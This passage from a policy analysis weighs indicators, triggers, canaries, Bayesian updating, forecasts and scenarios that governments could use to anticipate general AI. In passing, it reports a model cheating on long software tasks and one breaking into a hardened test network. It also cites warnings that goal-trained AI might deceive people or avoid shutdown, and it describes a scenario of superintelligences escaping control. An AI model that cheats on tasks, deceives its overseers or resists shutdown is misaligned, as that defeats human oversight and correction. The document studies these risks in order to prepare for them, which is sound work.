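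Only the broad definitions clearly include Astra. Two of them also include the classifier, so they do not distinguish a possible general AI from a program that finds tanks. The EU's definition separates the two, but it groups Astra with much weaker chatbots until the second threshold applies.

The definitions of AGI clearly exclude the classifier but do not settle whether Astra qualifies. Astra broke into AISI's hardened network, which is strong evidence of capability in cyberattack, one of the domains on Harrigan's list. The evidence for self-improvement is weaker because people at OpenAI still set the research priorities. The amendment does not specify whether a system must reach expert level in all the listed domains or only many of them, and Astra's status as general AI could depend on the answer.

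Under Section 1533, the Pentagon would have to assess the tank classifier but not a frontier model that 40 people in one of its research offices were trying out. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. The assessment method isn't due until June 2027, and the assessments, including the classifier's, aren't due until January 2028. Congress could add a second trigger based on what a system can do, such as its success on a cyber test, and the 40-person experiment would then qualify.

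## RAND's 2026 indicators and the step from data to warning

None of the American mandates specifies what evidence should lead officials to change a plan. Sarma and colleagues at RAND, who finished their forecasting study in early 2026, suggest five indicators for this purpose. They chose them to help settle "cruxes", the questions on which experts' forecasts depend. Suppose one researcher expects general AI by 2030 because she thinks today's methods need only more computing power, and another expects it in 2050 because he thinks a new method is needed. Good evidence on whether today's methods are enough should lead at least one of them to change their forecast.

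### Five indicators and how they have aged

| Indicator | Status in early 2026 | What progress would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) | Expert level on some tests that resist memorisation; well below it on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath | Whether current methods can produce genuine reasoning |
| R&D automation (AI's share of AI research) | Large reported gains in productivity; people still set strategy and think of new hypotheses | Whether AI could greatly speed up its own development |
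| Economic utility | Some workers more productive; no visible effect in national statistics | How long the economy takes to absorb a new ability |
| Compute investment | Largest training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Whether more computing power still produces more ability |
| Sensitive capabilities (cyber, biology, autonomous operations) | Broad knowledge; limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | Whether AI is moving from knowing about attacks to carrying them out |

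At least two of these statuses were out of date by the end of the year, because by then AI had nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, and GPT-6 Astra had broken into the UK's hardened test network without help. The first status was doubtful even at publication, because elsewhere in the same study Sarma and colleagues report that a Google model scored roughly 85% on ARC-AGI-2. An agency that adopts the list would have to update it every few months. RAND itself says annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

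None of the five indicators has a numerical threshold at which analysts should change their assessment, so two analysts could watch the same indicator and draw opposite conclusions. Some of the evidence is also unreliable. Sarma and colleagues suggest asking AI researchers how much AI helps them, but they also cite a METR trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools and believed they were 20% faster. The trial tested early-2025 tools, and newer ones may well help more, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

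The study also grades the robustness of six signals that people use to judge whether general AI is getting closer. The grades reflect consistency and independence, not accuracy in predicting dates. Growth in computing power, capital investment and the shift toward earlier forecasts get "high". Continued improvement of models with more data and computing power gets "medium", while predictions of particular dates and of economic effects get "low". The high grade for investment is hard to defend on independence. As the study points out, the companies that invest most also make some of the boldest predictions, and a company may spend heavily only because it fears falling behind a rival.

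Language models drafted most of the study under human direction, and the researchers found invented references, misattributed quotations and overconfident claims in the drafts. Each of the four coauthors then checked every reference. They noticed no consistent bias but could not rule out blind spots that the models share. Drafting with models seems acceptable for summarising published work, but a government should be careful about using it for an intelligence assessment, because the models come from companies whose progress the government would be assessing.

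### Triggers instead of trip wires

A trip wire commits a government to a particular response when an indicator crosses a threshold. Sarma and colleagues advise against trip wires because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts disagree about what crossing one means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. They add that AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were expected to challenge it for years, yet no single achievement changed policy dramatically.

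They do recommend triggers for reassessment, which commit officials only to rethinking their assumptions. A false alarm would then lead only to a few meetings, whereas a trip wire triggered by mistake could start a crash programme or a confrontation. But governments may have ignored those achievements because nobody had promised to respond, so the last argument against trip wires is weak.

Mengesha and colleagues think more highly of "if-then commitments", which some AI developers have adopted voluntarily. These require a developer to apply specified safeguards if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. They don't depend on predicting when the ability will appear, but someone still has to decide whether it has. Developers' published thresholds differ, and outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a model has crossed one. A government could sensibly compromise by making the review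 automatic, with a deadline and a named official in charge, without fixing the response in advance.

RAND gives two examples of triggers. The first is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. If that means at least two working weeks, or 80 hours, METR's figures suggest that AI will reach this trigger around January 2027 at a 50% success rate and early 2028 at 80%, assuming that its time horizon doubles every four months. GPT-5.6 Sol may have already passed it in June 2026, or fallen far short, depending on how one counts its cheating. RAND does not specify a success rate or how to count cheating.

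The second trigger is that AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Whether Anthropic's figures meet that threshold depends on what "substantially" means, and they cover only one company. Sarma and colleagues caution that rising automation may be needed just to keep progress at its current pace, in which case the trigger could be met without any acceleration.

Neither trigger has clearly been met, but both are close enough that debating whether a review is due could take longer than the review itself. Officials should hold the review now and use it to write more precise triggers.

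### Canaries

RAND's list does not show which abilities have to come before others, and neither did the White House milestones of 2016. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a way to find out. They named it after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. It has three steps:

1. Experts list the milestones on the way to some event, such as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.
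2. The experts draw a graph together. An arrow from one milestone to another means that the first helps make the second possible.
3. The milestones that lead to many others become the canaries, and analysts watch those most closely.

*Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), an earlier version of the 2021 paper, included a first trial of the method. For the 2021 version, Cremer and Whittlestone used 34 abilities that experts thought deep learning lacked, such as causal reasoning, common sense and recognising that an object still exists when it is out of sight. One candidate canary was "flexible memory", the ability to store knowledge so that it can be retrieved and updated. On their graph, flexible memory requires compact ways of representing information and helps make four other abilities possible: reinterpreting old data, learning from changing data, learning continuously, and coping with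 complex environments where rewards come long after the actions that earned them.

Memory looks like a good choice five years later. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with software that let it keep more of its own reasoning. The software was a workaround rather than true flexible memory, but the gain showed how much a model can improve with better memory.

The arrows are experts' best guesses, and AI need not acquire abilities in the order a person would. GPT-5, for example, got full marks in mathematics but could not remember the previous day's conversation. Cremer and Whittlestone also acknowledge that the method assumes a delay between a canary and what follows. An ability that unlocks many others could do so within months, so the milestone with the most connections may be the most informative and still leave hardly any time to prepare. They suggest adding estimates of the delays to the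 graph, which would make it far more useful for weapons procurement.

Speakers at the Federation of American Scientists' forum in September 2025 in effect treated reasoning as an early warning sign, because they expected it to lead to long-range planning, solving new problems and improving later AI systems. The signposts they wanted governments to watch, such as automated research and long periods of unsupervised work, would come later. They also warned that a system trained to achieve goals might deceive people or avoid shutdown, and that such failures could appear as lasting patterns of behaviour instead of isolated errors. An analyst could miss such a pattern by treating each odd result as a one-off fault.

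The forum's other warning sign, a rise in bioweapons activity, gives less notice because it appears only after someone has begun work, but it can confirm or contradict companies' test results.

### How far should one indicator move a judgement?

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival will have general AI within three years. She watches for a sudden large purchase of chips. She believes that a rival who is really that close would make such a purchase 80% of the time, and that one who isn't would do so 20% of the time. When she sees the purchase, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability:

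(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

In 1,000 such situations, the rival is close in 100, and the indicator fires in 80 of those. The indicator also fires in 180 of the 900 situations where the rival is not close. Of the 260 alarms, 80 are true, or about 31%, although people often expect an answer closer to 80%.

A second indicator of the same quality, such as the disappearance of leading researchers from journals, would fire in 64 of the 80 true alarms and 36 of the 180 false ones, so the probability would be 64 out of 100, or 64%. This works only if the indicators are independent, meaning that the chip purchase does not itself make the second signal more likely. If the second indicator is a newspaper article about the same purchase, it fires whenever the first does, and the probability stays at 31%. If the second signal copies the first in half of cases and is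 independent in the rest, the probability rises to 40%.

Many of the sources used to monitor AI progress are only partly independent. METR and AISI use the same method to measure time horizons, and press reports about research automation mostly repeat the companies' own figures. Sarma and colleagues call the shift toward earlier forecast dates a strong signal because it appears in several independent methods, but they warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Analysts should give agreement among such sources less weight than agreement among fully independent ones.

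The analyst also has to decide whether to raise the alarm when either indicator fires or only when both do.

| Rule | Real cases caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator fires | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Either of two fires | 96 | 324 | 23% |
| Both fire | 64 | 36 | 64% |

Waiting for both indicators removes four-fifths of the false alarms that a single indicator would cause, but misses more than a third of the real cases. If the analyst watches only for the chip purchase and sees none, that is also evidence, and the probability falls from 10% to about 3%. But she has to be fairly sure she would have seen a purchase, and a rival that hides its chips can make her overconfident.

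The 80% and 20% figures are invented. Nobody can measure the first, because no country has yet built general AI. The second is easier to estimate, since analysts can check how often an indicator has appeared for countries and companies that turned out not to be close to general AI. It also strongly affects the result. If the false-alarm rate were 40% instead of 20%, one indicator would raise the probability only to 18%.

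### Forecasts as a starting point

Published forecasts are an obvious source for the 10% in the example. Sarma and colleagues summarise a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute published newer estimates in June 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters have unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, included dates in its July 2026 list of questions on AGI.

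| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
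| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", by the site's own criteria | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | The "first general AI system", by the site's own criteria | October 2032 |

The dates span 88 years, and much of the difference comes from how the questions were asked. Metaculus needs checkable criteria, and these set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Their median chance of that is 80%, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%.

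Even the RAND study defines the target of the 2047 forecast inconsistently. The summary defines it as AI outperforming people at every task, but a later chapter uses a much easier standard, AI doing most professions as well as a typical person. A planner who used the second definition would think the researchers expected much slower progress than they did.

The forecasters' record is poor. In a review of 95 old predictions about AI, those made by experts were indistinguishable from those made by non-experts. More recent tests used questions with checkable answers. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023 and found that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. The experts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute also thinks its median expert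 has predicted substantially slower progress than has occurred.

The Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasters whose estimates keep moving in the same direction are probably reacting too slowly to new evidence. This is a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the published medians, but not to assume that the trend will continue. In 2025, some forecasters who had predicted especially early dates moved them later, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who went from about 2027 to about 2030.

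An analyst should therefore try several starting estimates. One indicator firing raises a 5% estimate to 17% and a 30% estimate to 63%, about as high as the analyst in the example gets with two. Two officials who disagree after seeing the same evidence may only have started from different forecasts, which they can check by writing down their starting figures.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two improvements. The first is to hold regular forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, so that forecasters build up a record before anyone relies on their views about general AI. The second is to ask conditional questions, such as how the forecast date would change if a government restricted chip exports, so that officials can see what effect their own choices might have.

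### Planning for several futures

Scenario planning means deciding what to do in several possible futures without agreeing on which is most likely. Defence planners already use it to prepare for a war over Taiwan. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a Canadian attempt to do the same for AI. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, held a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials and AI researchers.

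The organisers built their scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. For speed alone, they considered five paths to 2030, from a stall to exponential growth. They then chose five scenarios that exposed neglected risks, whether or not these were likely.

| Scenario for 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
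|---|---|---|
| AI stalls near its current level but becomes easier to control | Misuse | Encourage adoption; strengthen cyberdefences |
| Advanced AI, short of AGI, leaves society vulnerable | Economic upheaval; people gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage disruption; coordinate regulation |
| Two or more controllable superintelligences compete | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | International cooperation to prevent conflict |
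| One actor controls the only superintelligence | Global tyranny | International cooperation so that it serves everyone |
| One or more superintelligences escape control | Human extinction | International cooperation to prevent their development |

A planner can use the table to find actions that help in several rows. Stronger cyberdefences appear only in the first row, but they would surely help in the others. The right response to superintelligence, by contrast, depends on whether anyone can control it. A government should therefore want indicators of controllability as well as capability, but none of RAND's five covers controllability.

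The scenarios leave out the case that matters most here, in which AI stays at roughly the human level for several years. The second scenario stops short of AGI, and the third begins with superintelligence. A period of roughly human-level AI could easily last through much of a combat aircraft's service life. Sarma and colleagues also report that in exercises held in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Organisers should specify the definition and the timeline in writing, and repeat the exercise with different ones.

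The choice of scenarios can distort a plan. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list that way. Britain put an influenza pandemic at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020 but did not prepare for people without symptoms to spread the disease, as they did with COVID-19. To reduce this bias, Mengesha and colleagues choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, and write a scenario for each of the eight combinations. They do this separately for cyberattack, biological attack, loss of control and concentration of power.

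In a small trial, the abilities to mobilise institutions quickly and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules tested. If a larger trial produced the same result, governments could start developing both abilities without first settling their disagreements about timelines.

### False alarms, races and ignored warnings

Preparing too early has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that favour large companies over start-ups, limits that weaken defensive uses of AI, and research that nobody attempts. They also note that the threat of catastrophe can justify almost any precaution if nobody considers the harms of the precaution itself.

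An action is worth taking when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose that a wrong assumption about AI would cost an aircraft programme $1 billion to correct late. A $20 million study that would prevent this is worthwhile at any probability above 2%, so the analyst's original estimate of 10% is enough. A $500 million redesign needs a probability above 50%, which in the example above she reaches only after observing two independent indicators. Officials can therefore respond to a weak warning with a cheap measure, such as a study, instead of ignoring it or committing to a redesign.

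A second objection is that forecasts can bring about what they predict. Early dates attract money and talent to AI, which may make it arrive sooner. Gordon Moore, whose forecast of steady progress in computer chips became the industry's planning target, called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An official American estimate that general AI was three years away could have the same effect in Beijing. Keeping the estimate secret would reduce that risk, but outsiders could not then correct it, and a leak might look like proof of a hidden project. Publishing a range of scenarios, along with the evidence that would make each less likely, and announcing when an expected sign has not appeared would be safer. That would not stop companies from racing, since they already have commercial reasons to.

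Warnings also fail when nobody is responsible for acting on them. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a coordination centre for advanced AI, modelled partly on the US National Counterterrorism Center. It would combine intelligence, operational planning and policy analysis, but would not direct AI development. The Federation also wants secure channels through which companies could report worrying behaviour without fear of unclear or punitive consequences. The centre would help gather scattered information, but even good warnings could still go to people without the authority or money to respond. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want governments to decide who will act, and with what powers, well before AI crosses any threshold.

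For the 2038 aircraft, that could be a single written rule: if an outside tester finds that AI can complete 80-hour software projects four times out of five, the programme's chief engineer must review the aircraft's cyberdefences within 60 days and tell the official who controls the budget what any changes would cost.
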